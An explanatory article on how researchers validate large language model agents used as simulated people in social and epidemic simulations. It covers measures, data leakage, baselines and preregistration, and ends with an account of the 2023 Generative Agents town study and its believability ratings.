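# Validating large language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers in social simulation

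## How LLM agents differ from rule-based agents, and what validation means

Social simulation uses computer models to study how people's individual decisions and interactions produce collective outcomes such as segregated cities, market crashes or epidemics. One of its main tools is the agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people, called agents, each act on their own circumstances and affect one another. For most of the method's history, modellers used rules or equations to specify how agents decide. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a large language model (LLM), a system like the one behind ChatGPT, which has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The modeller describes a person and a situation in words, and the LLM's reply becomes the simulated person's decision. Validation means testing whether these decisions, and the collective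 outcomes they produce, are close enough to real ones for the simulation's purpose.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The classic agent-based model can be run by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed two kinds of counters at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each counter stood for a resident who wanted at least half of the neighbours in the eight surrounding squares to be of the same kind. Dissatisfied residents moved to the nearest empty square that met this demand, until nobody wanted to move. At the start, 43 of the 138 residents were dissatisfied, and on average about half of a resident's neighbours were of the same kind. By the end, that share had risen to about four-fifths, although residents required only half.

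Schelling concluded that one can usually not infer people's motives from an aggregate pattern, so a segregated city does not prove that its residents wanted segregation. Likewise, mild preferences can segregate a checkerboard, but this does not prove that they segregated Chicago. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and did not claim that individual choice was more powerful than either. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation in America came about. According to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), an agent-based model can offer a sufficient explanation of a pattern but never a necessary one, because other mechanisms could have produced it.

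### A resident who stays at home, written as a rule

Schelling's residents respond only to who lives next door. Many simulations need people who respond to information. Suppose that the residents of a small town read a notice each morning giving the percentage of the town that caught a new virus the day before, and that each resident then decides whether to stay at home. A modeller can write this as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1. With x for the percentage in the notice,

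P(stay at home) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The parameter a sets how many people stay at home when there are no cases, and b sets how strongly they respond as cases rise. With the illustrative values a = −2 and b = 0.5, 12% of residents stay at home when the notice shows zero, 50% when it shows 4%, and 88% when it shows 8%. Each day the program draws a random number for each resident to turn the probability into a decision. Those who go out meet others and may catch the virus or pass it on.

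The equation shows this agent's entire decision rule. For example, a resident's own cough makes no difference, because the equation has no term for it. A statistician can estimate a and b, with a margin of error for each, from a record of what real people did on days with different notices. The modeller can also set b to zero, rerun the simulated epidemic, and attribute the whole difference to people's response to the notice.

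### The validation problem before language models

A rule that anyone can read may still be wrong. Suppose phone records from the town show the share of people at home rising from 12% to 50% as new cases climb from zero to 4%. The rule above fits these records, but so might a model in which nobody reads the notice and the sick and their carers stay in, or one in which employers close their offices when cases rise. If the newspaper stops printing the figure, people go back out in the first model, but nothing changes in the other two. A modeller who wants to know whether notices work has to know which mechanism is right, and can't tell from the phone records. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) distinguishes data that follow each agent over time from aggregate series, which are all the modeller has when nobody observed the individuals. Much of the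 difficulty in telling which model is right comes from having only aggregate data.

Free parameters make it even harder to tell why a model fits the data. A realistic version of the town would add terms for symptoms, age and weariness with staying in. The disease adds more parameters, including how infectious it is, how many people a resident meets and how long an illness lasts. A low epidemic peak can then come from a milder virus or from more cautious residents, and many combinations will fit about equally well. *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* reports that about half of the agent-based models it tested had at least one parameter whose value could not be determined from the data. Checking every combination soon becomes infeasible. With ten values per parameter, a model with two parameters needs 100 runs, and one with ten parameters needs ten billion.

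In *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) wrote that research over the previous decade had substantially advanced validation methods. Even so, Larooij and Törnberg count weak empirical grounding as one of two main reasons agent-based models never caught on widely in the social sciences. The other is that the simulated people were too crude, following if-then rules with little room for memory, emotion or social norms.

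### The same resident as an LLM agent

LLMs seemed to offer a less crude way to model behaviour than hand-written rules. Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, argued that epidemic modellers had no validated general theory of how people change their behaviour during an outbreak, and that the data to build one were hard to get. Instead of writing a rule, they described the situation to an LLM, which has learned from a great deal of text about how people behave in comparable situations, and used its reply. Other modellers hoped LLMs would allow cheap, repeatable experiments in settings where, according to Li and Tao (2026) in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, studies with real people are costly, slow or ethically constrained.

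*Crowd* (2024), a software framework that reimplements the epidemic model, illustrates the appeal of LLM agents with a resident described as reckless, who may go out no matter how many cases the town reports. A rule-based model could include the same behaviour by adding a term for recklessness, but the modeller would have to think of that term and estimate its size. An LLM spares the modeller both steps, though the effect of recklessness it produces may not match the effect in real people.

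Williams and colleagues set their model in an invented town, Dewberry Hollow, with an invented virus, Catasat. On every simulated day, the program writes a prompt for each resident. The prompt gives the resident's name, age (between 18 and 64), personality traits and a short biography, in which the resident likes the town, has friends there and goes to the office every day. It then has a section labelled memories, with three kinds of information: the resident's health (normal, a light cough, or a fever and a cough), a description of the virus as airborne and of unknown deadliness, and a newspaper report of the percentage of the town newly infected the day before, such as 4.4%. The prompt ends with a statement that the resident works to earn money and a question about whether the resident should stay at home for the entire day, and why.

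A few lines of code then check the reply for a yes or a no. The resident stays away from everybody for the day if the answer is yes, and meets up to five others if it is no. After that, the model is rule-based again, and the virus passes with a fixed probability of 0.1 at each contact between an infected and a susceptible person.

Several parts of this set-up shape the decision, and a modeller has to choose every one of them:

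- The base model and its version. Williams and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a dated release from OpenAI. Swapping in a later release means swapping the decision-maker.
- The persona, which is the description of the person in the prompt. In Dewberry Hollow each agent has a positive or a negative version of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, at even odds.
- The memory, meaning whatever the prompt carries over from earlier. Residents of Dewberry Hollow receive only a daily reminder of current facts, so they have no past weeks indoors to grow tired of. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) puts a personal diary and the current level of restrictions into each weekly prompt so that fatigue can build up, and the 2023 generative agents study gave its agents a store of past experiences to draw on.
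- The wording of everything else, including the notice and the question.
- The sampling temperature, a number that sets how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Near zero, the same prompt gives almost the same reply every time. At higher settings the same resident may stay in on one run and go out on the next.
- The answer format and the code that reads it. Out of about 68,000 replies in Dewberry Hollow, fewer than 0.33% contained neither a yes nor a no. The program counted those as a no, which sent the resident out.

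A modeller can record all of this and read every prompt and reply, but there is no a or b to read. The modeller can still estimate something like these parameters by collecting many decisions and fitting a curve to them, as Williams and colleagues did with 66,960 decisions. Symptoms and reported cases both raised the odds of staying at home, and the effect of cases weakened at higher levels, so the two-parameter curve above would be too simple for these agents. The fit also produced a negative coefficient for conscientiousness, which no modeller had specified. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the exercise with 462 decisions by a different LLM, DeepSeek, on the same prompt. The coefficients have the same signs, but the response levels off more sharply (a squared term of −1.77 against −0.65).

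These estimates describe an LLM's behaviour. Neither dataset contains any human decisions, and a narrow margin of error means only that the researchers queried the LLM many times. Fitting a curve to an LLM's replies does not tie the agent to people, as estimating b from a record of real behaviour did for the rule-based resident.

Varying one thing at a time is also harder with sentences than with numbers. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) changed the line about working for money so that the resident already had enough savings. They expected more people to stay at home, since nobody now needed the day's pay, but more went out. They guess that the LLM treated a person who works without needing to as someone who enjoys going to work. If so, the edit changed both the resident's savings and their attitude to the job, although the new wording mentioned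 only the savings. They also point out that a prompt can be phrased in endless ways, whereas a numerical parameter has a range. A Virginia Tech dissertation with the same title as the 2023 paper, *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), covers runs with 21 LLM configurations and concludes that the prompt and the LLM are both parameters of any finding. By that count, the LLM agent has more free parameters than the rule it replaced, and most of them have no numerical scale.

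A simulation can combine rules with LLMs. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, favour building LLMs into established agent-based platforms, so that part of the model stays transparent. Dewberry Hollow already combines the two, since only the decision to stay at home comes from the LLM.

### What validation means

Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, sets out the usual definitions for judging simulations, which predate LLMs. Verification means checking that the program does what its designer intended. In Dewberry Hollow, that includes checking that the prompt contains yesterday's figure and that a resident who answers yes stays at home. These checks matter because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, some findings from older agent-based models turned out to be software bugs.

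Calibration means adjusting a model until it fits known data, for instance choosing a and b so that the simulated town reproduces the spring wave of an epidemic. Validation means establishing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use, and it needs data not used in the fitting, such as the autumn wave. Sargent calls splitting existing records in this way historical data validation. In predictive validation, the modeller makes a forecast and then compares it with what happens.

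The closest equivalent to calibration for LLM agents is usually rewriting the prompt. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that nearly all relied on prompting alone, generally to make behaviour look more plausible. A modeller who rewords a prompt until the simulated spring wave looks right has calibrated the model, just like one who tunes b, and needs fresh data to validate it for the same reason.

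A model has face validity when knowledgeable people judge that it or its behaviour looks reasonable. Carol, a resident of Dewberry Hollow, stayed at home one day when she had a light cough and the newspaper reported new infections in 0.7% of the town. On another day she went to work because infections were fairly low and she needed the money. An epidemiologist might well find both decisions sensible, but they don't show whether 20% or 70% of real people with a light cough would have stayed at home. Li and Tao warn that an agent can produce a convincing transcript from the wrong decision process. Williams and colleagues also compare their agents with real behaviour only loosely. The agents isolate more as cases rise, and the epidemic comes in waves, which the paper describes as qualitatively consistent with studies of real outbreaks. As the phone records showed, three rival mechanisms could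 pass that test.

Larooij and Törnberg separate internal from external validation. Internal validation examines the model itself, such as its coherence and its stability when settings change. External validation checks the model against human data, well-documented behaviour or human judgement. Face validity therefore usually counts as external, though it is subjective. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) seeks firmer external evidence by comparing LLM agents with people who took part in real-life outbreak games. Sargent uses "internal validity" more narrowly, for how much a model's results vary between runs through chance alone, while experimental psychologists use it for whether a study has isolated a cause. A simulated town can be coherent, stable and repeatable even if its residents behave unlike real people, so Larooij and Törnberg treat internal tests as closer to verification than to proof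 that a model represents the world.

The most important standard is operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its stated purpose over the range of conditions in which people will use it. Someone therefore has to specify the purpose, the output, the conditions and the tolerable error. Sargent advises setting the tolerable error before building the model or very early in the process. In the stay-at-home example, the requirement might be that the simulated share of people at home is within five percentage points of the real share whenever the figure in the notice is between 0% and 5%. Meeting that requirement would not show that the model is accurate when the figure is 20%. It also would not show that the model correctly predicts which of two notices keeps more people at home, because the difference between their effects could be smaller than a five-point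 error.

According to Sargent, a model is invalid if it fails one test within its intended range, but passing under many conditions does not guarantee that it is valid under the others. High confidence usually cannot be achieved when nobody can collect data on the real system, because the outbreak has not happened or the policy does not exist yet. Researchers can then only explore the model's behaviour thoroughly and compare it with other models that have passed their own tests. This limit is a particular problem for LLM agents, since part of their appeal was that they could stand in for people where studies with real people are hard to run.

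## Choosing the claim, the human data and the measures

Sargent advises modellers to set a tolerable error in advance, so they must first decide which output it applies to. A single run of the simulated town produces individual decisions, group averages and an epidemic curve, and LLM agents can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

### What has to match

Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity a simulation is meant to deliver, and have the modeller specify it at the start. In the town with the daily infection notice, it could be any of six kinds of thing:

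| What must match | Example of the claim | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| An average | Half the town stays at home when the notice shows 4% | The share of people at home |
| A distribution | A third of residents never stay in, and a tenth always do | Each person's number of days at home |
| A subgroup difference | Parents stay in more often than other adults | The same, with family status |
| A named individual | This resident will stay in tomorrow | Decisions by the person the agent represents |
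| A treatment effect | Printing the notice keeps an extra 10% of people at home | An experiment in which only some people see the notice |
| A collective pattern | The epidemic comes in two waves | The course of real outbreaks |

LLM agents can match the average human answer while getting the distribution of answers wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic sample (a set of LLM agents questioned as survey respondents) from 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average answer was typically within 0.06 of the human average. But the agents' answers varied less than the humans' (an average variance of 0.06 against 0.10), and on 20 of 22 questions their distribution differed detectably from the human one.

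Treatment effects are harder still, because the agents have to get the difference between two averages right. Suppose 40% of people stay at home without the notice and 50% with it. Agents that give 50% and 60% are ten points too high both times but get the effect exactly right. Agents that give 37% and 53% are never more than three points out, but they put the effect at 16 points instead of 10.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this kind of gap in an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small LLMs missed individual people's answers by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly worse than two regression models, which missed by 23 to 24. But the LLMs' errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', roughly 9 points compared with 4. The regressions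 had an advantage because they had learned from human answers, but the result still shows that models with similar accuracy on answers can differ greatly in their accuracy on effects.

Li and Ji also chose prompts by how well the agents matched people who had received no intervention, as a modeller without experimental data would have to. Prompts that included examples of similar respondents gave the best match for all three LLMs, but they made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of LLM and outcome. Tuning agents to one target can therefore make them less accurate on another.

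LLMs that reproduce average effects may still miss differences between subgroups and individuals. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins, LLM agents each built from detailed data on one real person to answer as that person would. The twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average.

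A match on attitudes also does not guarantee a match on behaviour. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports average scores of 66 out of 100 for attitudes and 56 for behaviour on a benchmark of security and privacy studies. Li and Ji found a correlation of 0.11 between people's belief in climate change and how much they did about it, compared with 0.39 for one LLM's agents. Comparing agents with a survey of people's willingness to isolate therefore does not test whether the agents isolate as people do.

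For collective patterns, Sen and colleagues recommend checking the agents separately from the final outcome, since different individual behaviour can produce the same pattern. Even crude agents can produce a realistic pattern. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of simulated birds that flock convincingly by following three simple rules.

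### Choosing the human data

Surveys suit claims about averages, distributions and subgroups, since they can reach large representative samples, but they record only what people report. Behavioural records, such as the town's phone data, show what people did. A modeller usually needs an experiment to find out what difference the notice made.

Published experiments are noisy. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated a large set of psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Agents that reproduce an original effect at full size may therefore be matching an error. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, found that few validation studies account for noise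 or bias in their human data.

The remaining option is to run a new human study alongside the simulation, with the same wording for people and agents. This costs some of the money the simulation was supposed to save, but it gives the best protection against data leakage.

### Data leakage and the defences against it

Data leakage occurs when the LLM's training data included the study, result or pattern used to test it, so a match may reflect recall rather than simulation. Modellers want an LLM to learn from accounts of past epidemics how frightened people behave. But if they test the agents on one of those same epidemics, success is weak evidence of how well the agents would simulate the next one.

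Hullman and colleagues state formally that, to infer from tested scenarios how well an LLM will do on untested ones, a researcher generally needs to know that its training included no scenario from the whole population of interest. Researchers seldom check this. Of the 53 studies in a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one had compared LLM predictions on new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

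*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the treatment effects in a set of American survey experiments, and about as strongly in a collection of unpublished studies. The result for unpublished studies is good evidence that recall of published findings does not explain the whole match. However, the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. Unpublished studies also tend to get published, and later LLMs may then train on them.

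A newly fielded study avoids this because the answers do not exist yet. Bafna and colleagues registered their agents' predictions in July 2026, before the survey went out, so the LLM could not have memorised the responses. Its training data could still have included similar ones, since ten of the 22 questions had appeared in an earlier wave of the survey. Without those ten, however, the correlation between predicted and actual question averages rose from 0.71 to 0.80, so memory of the earlier wave is unlikely to explain the agents' accuracy. But new studies take time to run. This one tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and its result may not hold for the models that have replaced it.

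Researchers can also use human data from after the LLM's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test built from biomedical papers, lists cutoffs for eight current models that range from September 2025 to June 2026, which leaves little time for suitable human studies to appear. Publication dates can mislead because results may have appeared earlier in preprints, and the benchmark excluded 95 candidate papers for this reason. It also warns against telling a model to ignore what it learned after some date, since models use the later knowledge anyway. Using data from after the cutoff does not help if the agent can search the web. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) treats retrieval as a separate channel for leakage, even when the answer postdates training.

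A cheaper option is to alter a known task, for example by changing the payoffs in a game or renaming the virus, as Williams and colleagues did with Catasat. But Wu and colleagues note that LLMs can infer the original scenario even after a researcher removes the identifying details. They also question whether conventions that emerge among LLM agents merely reflect the training text. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) adds that an LLM may recognise that it is in an experiment, infer the purpose and adapt its answers. Altering a task can also change how people respond to it, in which case the old human data no longer apply.

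Hullman and colleagues describe a more careful form of alteration. The researcher lists every variant of a game that the claim covers, such as all combinations of group size and starting money, and collects human choices for a random sample of them. The researcher then uses part of the sample to choose the prompt and the rest to measure accuracy. The accuracy estimate holds even if the LLM has memorised some variants, but only for games on the list. Hullman and colleagues also mention models with fully documented training data, which would let researchers check for leakage directly. However, the largest proprietary models usually imitate people best, and their developers rarely release the training data.

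### Measures and a worked example

In a study where each of n people has a matching agent, hᵢ is person i's answer and sᵢ is the simulated answer. The averages are h̄ and s̄, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures that together cover individuals, averages and spread.

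Accuracy is one minus the mean absolute deviation, as a fraction of the answer scale:

accuracy = 1 − (Σ|sᵢ − hᵢ| / n) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

The correlation across people shows whether agents with higher answers represent people with higher answers:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

The difference in means, in human standard deviations, shows how far the agents are off on average:

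Δ = (s̄ − h̄) / SD(human)

The ratio of standard deviations compares the spread:

ratio = SD(simulated) / SD(human)

A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, meaning that simulated answers vary less than human ones.

Two distributions can share an average and a spread and still have different shapes, so a claim about a distribution needs a distance between the two. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is a natural choice. With equal numbers of people and agents, one sorts both lists of answers from lowest to highest and averages the gaps between the pairs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) applies it to simulated business experiments, on the grounds that agents can reproduce the direction of an effect without reproducing the range of human decisions. For categories with no order, such as car, bus or bicycle, one can use the total variation distance. With pₖ and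 qₖ for the shares of people and agents that choose option k,

TVD = ½ Σ|pₖ − qₖ|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

Now let five people answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare three sets of agents, listed in the same order as the people:

| Agents' answers | Accuracy | Correlation | Difference in means | Ratio of SDs | Wasserstein distance |
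|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.76 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 1 | −1.26 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.52 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agents that all say 6 have the highest accuracy and the right average, but they show no variation. Their accuracy is high because 6 is the median human answer, and no other fixed answer has a smaller average error. Accuracy can therefore favor under-dispersed agents. The agents that say 0 to 4 all answer too low, but they put the five people in the right order, which may be enough to find the most cautious residents. The last set reproduces the human distribution perfectly but reverses the order of the people, so it would serve for a claim about the distribution but be useless for one about individuals.

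The two distances can also rank the agents differently. The agents that all say 6 are closer to the people than those that say 0 to 4 on the Wasserstein distance, but further away on total variation (0.8 against 0.6). Total variation counts only exact overlaps and ignores how far apart the other answers are.

Correlations from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers compute them in different ways. Peng and colleagues correlate the answers of digital twins with those of people separately for each question. An earlier twin study correlated them across questions for each person and reported much higher figures. If nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, an agent that knows nothing about the individual can still score well across questions.

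None of these measures tests a treatment effect. For that, the modeller compares the simulated change with the human change:

effect error = |(s̄ with notice − s̄ without) − (h̄ with notice − h̄ without)|

### Baselines and ceilings

An accuracy score means little without the score that uninformed guessing would get. In the worked example, agents that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average about 0.65, so an accuracy of 0.60 is worse than random guessing.

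Some benchmarks build the guess into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 45 LLMs with human answers from 20 datasets. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(human, LLM) / TVD(human, uniform))

where "uniform" gives every option the same share. (In practice they average the denominator over each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.8, and ten models fell below zero. All are now old, but the formula applies equally well to new ones.

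The sensible guess is different for rare behaviour. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) includes a yes-or-no prediction task about video browsing where the right answer is yes only about 9% of the time. The task is scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted yeses that are right with the share of actual yeses that the predictor finds. Randomly answering yes 9% of the time scores about 9%, and always answering yes scores 16%. Human predictors average 50%, so an agent that scored 45% would be doing nearly as well as a person.

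A modeller who claims that rich personal data improve the agents should compare them with agents that lack those data. Peng and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for an LLM told nothing about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.748 for full digital twins built from over 500 answers. By this measure, nearly all the improvement over chance came from the LLM's general knowledge.

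A simple statistical model is another useful comparison, because it takes little compute and anyone can inspect it. The regressions in Li and Ji's study beat the LLMs on treatment effects. But in the Baltimore survey, two statistical baselines built from the previous year's answers did much worse than the LLM at ranking the new questions by their averages (correlations of 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.71).

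An agent can't be expected to reproduce people's answers better than they do themselves. Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the test-retest ceiling, which is how closely people reproduce their own answers when asked again, often about two weeks later. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 2,000 digital twins reached 72% accuracy, or 88% of the ceiling, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with about 82% accuracy. Dividing by the ceiling raises the score but doesn't correct for chance. Random answers scored 63% in Peng and colleagues' own study, and if they would have scored the same in the earlier one, they would have reached 77% of its ceiling.

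For group results, Bafna and colleagues estimated a ceiling by repeatedly splitting their human respondents into random halves. The halves ranked the questions by average answer almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the LLM's lower correlation of 0.71 reflects real error. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35. The LLM's 0.08 was still lower, but even a perfect simulation would have scored low on that test.

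### Preregistration and the pass mark

A researcher who picks targets, measures and baselines after seeing the results can almost always find a favourable combination, because there are so many to choose from. Vaccaro illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of LLM, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to its reverse, so a researcher could have reported either.

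Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In Vaccaro's template for LLM experiments, researchers state the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the rules for discarding replies, the main outcome and the decision rule. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since a new run takes seconds and costs pennies. Outsiders cannot easily verify that report, though they can verify the order of events if the human data do not exist yet at registration, as in the Baltimore study.

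The decision rule should include a pass mark, and researchers often set it low. In a 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman criticises replications in which an effect counts as reproduced if it has the right direction, however wrong its size. Bafna and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, and the agents passed four of six tests, but a pass required only evidence that the correlation was above zero. A version of the LLM with extra training on earlier survey answers passed the test on variance with a correlation of 0.44, where the human halves reached 0.92. The test detected a real signal but did not establish that it was strong enough to guide the choice of survey questions. A pass mark based on the decision at hand, like the five-point margin for the town, would test that directly.

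### Keeping the claim within the test

Wu and colleagues propose that researchers limit their claims to what they have tested and always compare the variance of agents' behaviour, as well as the mean, with human data. They argue that LLMs tend to act as an "average persona" because training favours common responses over unusual ones.

In the first situation, the agents vary too little but their average is about right. Wu and colleagues give the example of a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but far fewer of them fell in between. In this situation, Wu and colleagues would allow claims about qualitative collective patterns, such as where guesses cluster. Claims about exact proportions need more caution, and they advise against interpreting individual agents' decisions. In the second situation, the average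 is wrong as well, and the simulation may not support any conclusions about real people.

How much variance matters depends on the research question. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether one could still answer it if every agent behaved like the population average. Schelling's model passes this test because its residents all have the same preference and they still segregate. A model would fail if it had five residents who stay at home once at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. The first resident stays at home, then the second, and so on until all five do. If all five had the average threshold of 2, none of them would stay at home.

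Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that 14 made some comparison with human behaviour, two of them only with findings in earlier literature. All 14 checked the mean and nine checked the variance. Of the nine studies whose questions depended most on differences between agents, only four checked both. Most conclusions were cautious, with 18 of the 21 studies claiming only qualitative collective patterns. Of the three that made quantitative claims, one had not checked variance and another had found it too low.

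The framework is easy to apply, but mean and variance cover only part of the list at the start of this section. The agents that answered 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 would match on both but put the people in reverse order. Agents could also match the mean and variance of days spent at home and still respond wrongly to the notice, so a claim about the notice needs to be checked separately against an experiment.

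## Judging believability: the 2023 generative agents study and after

Accuracy, spread and treatment effects can only be measured against human data. Many researchers have instead asked judges whether simulated behaviour looks human. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) did this with a town of 25 LLM agents and prompted much of the later work on LLM-based simulation. Its goal was believability, the illusion of life that has long been a standard aim for characters in games and animation.

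### A town of 25 agents

The town, Smallville, resembles the video game The Sims, with houses, a café, a bar, a college dorm and shops. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each resident's occupation and relationships. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, lives with his wife and his son, who studies music, and likes his neighbour Sam Moore. At each time step, gpt-3.5-turbo writes a sentence saying what the resident is doing, and the game turns it into movement. Residents who meet may start a conversation, which the same model writes.

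The program saves everything an agent perceives in a "memory stream", a list of short sentences with the times at which each was created and last used. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program scores every memory and includes only the top ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved it. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the LLM gives when the memory is created; cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program then rescales each score so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

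Suppose a student is talking to a classmate about a chemistry test. With illustrative values, the student's memory of this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. The memory of yesterday's chemistry lecture might score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.8, so it would enter the prompt first.

Agents that relied on retrieval alone were poor at drawing conclusions. When asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The researchers therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of an agent's recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the LLM the agent's 100 latest memories and asked for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then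 retrieved memories for each question, asked the LLM to draw insights and cite the memories that supported them, and stored the insights as new memories that later reflections could build on. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The third component is planning. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a plausible answer each time. To plan, the LLM first drafts the agent's day in five to eight chunks, then divides these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Throughout the day, the program prompts the LLM to decide whether the agent should stick to the plan or react to what it has just seen.

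### The interviews and the judges

To test the agents, Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days and then interviewed the residents. They wrote five questions in each of five categories:

- self-knowledge, such as a request for an introduction
- memory, such as who is running for mayor
- plans, such as what the agent will be doing at 10 am tomorrow
- reactions, such as what the agent would do if breakfast were burning
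- reflections, such as whom the agent would like to spend time with, and why

Each question got five answers. One came from the full system and three from versions with parts removed. All four could draw on the same two days of experience, except for whatever the researchers had switched off. A crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, wrote the fifth in the agent's voice after watching a replay of its life and reading its memories. The researchers checked one answer from each crowdworker and had four of the 25 sets rewritten. They wanted a baseline of basic human competence rather than the best that people can do.

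The judges were 100 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each watched a replay of one agent's life, could read all its memories, and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo in chess. If two versions have the same rating, each should be ranked above the other about half the time.

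| Source of the answers | Rating | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No memory stream at all | 21.21 | 0.70 |

A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several sets of ranks differ by more than chance, found a significant difference among the five conditions (H = 150.29, p < 0.001). Follow-up tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, found significant differences between every pair except the bottom two. The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes independent groups, but every judge ranked all five conditions. The differences are so large, however, that a more suitable test would almost certainly give the same result.

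Each component helped, but the paper's reported gap of about eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions is easy to misread. In TrueSkill, σ measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much judges or answers vary. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, as ratings centred near 25 suggest, the full system would beat the version with no memory stream in about 93% of comparisons, the crowdworkers in 88%, and the version without reflection in only 69%.

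### A party, a candidacy and some odd lunches

Park and colleagues also looked at the town as a whole. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, eight of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The researchers traced each agent's answer to a conversation in its memory, so none had made it up. The share of the 300 possible pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs).

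Five of the 12 agents invited to the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments when interviewed, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

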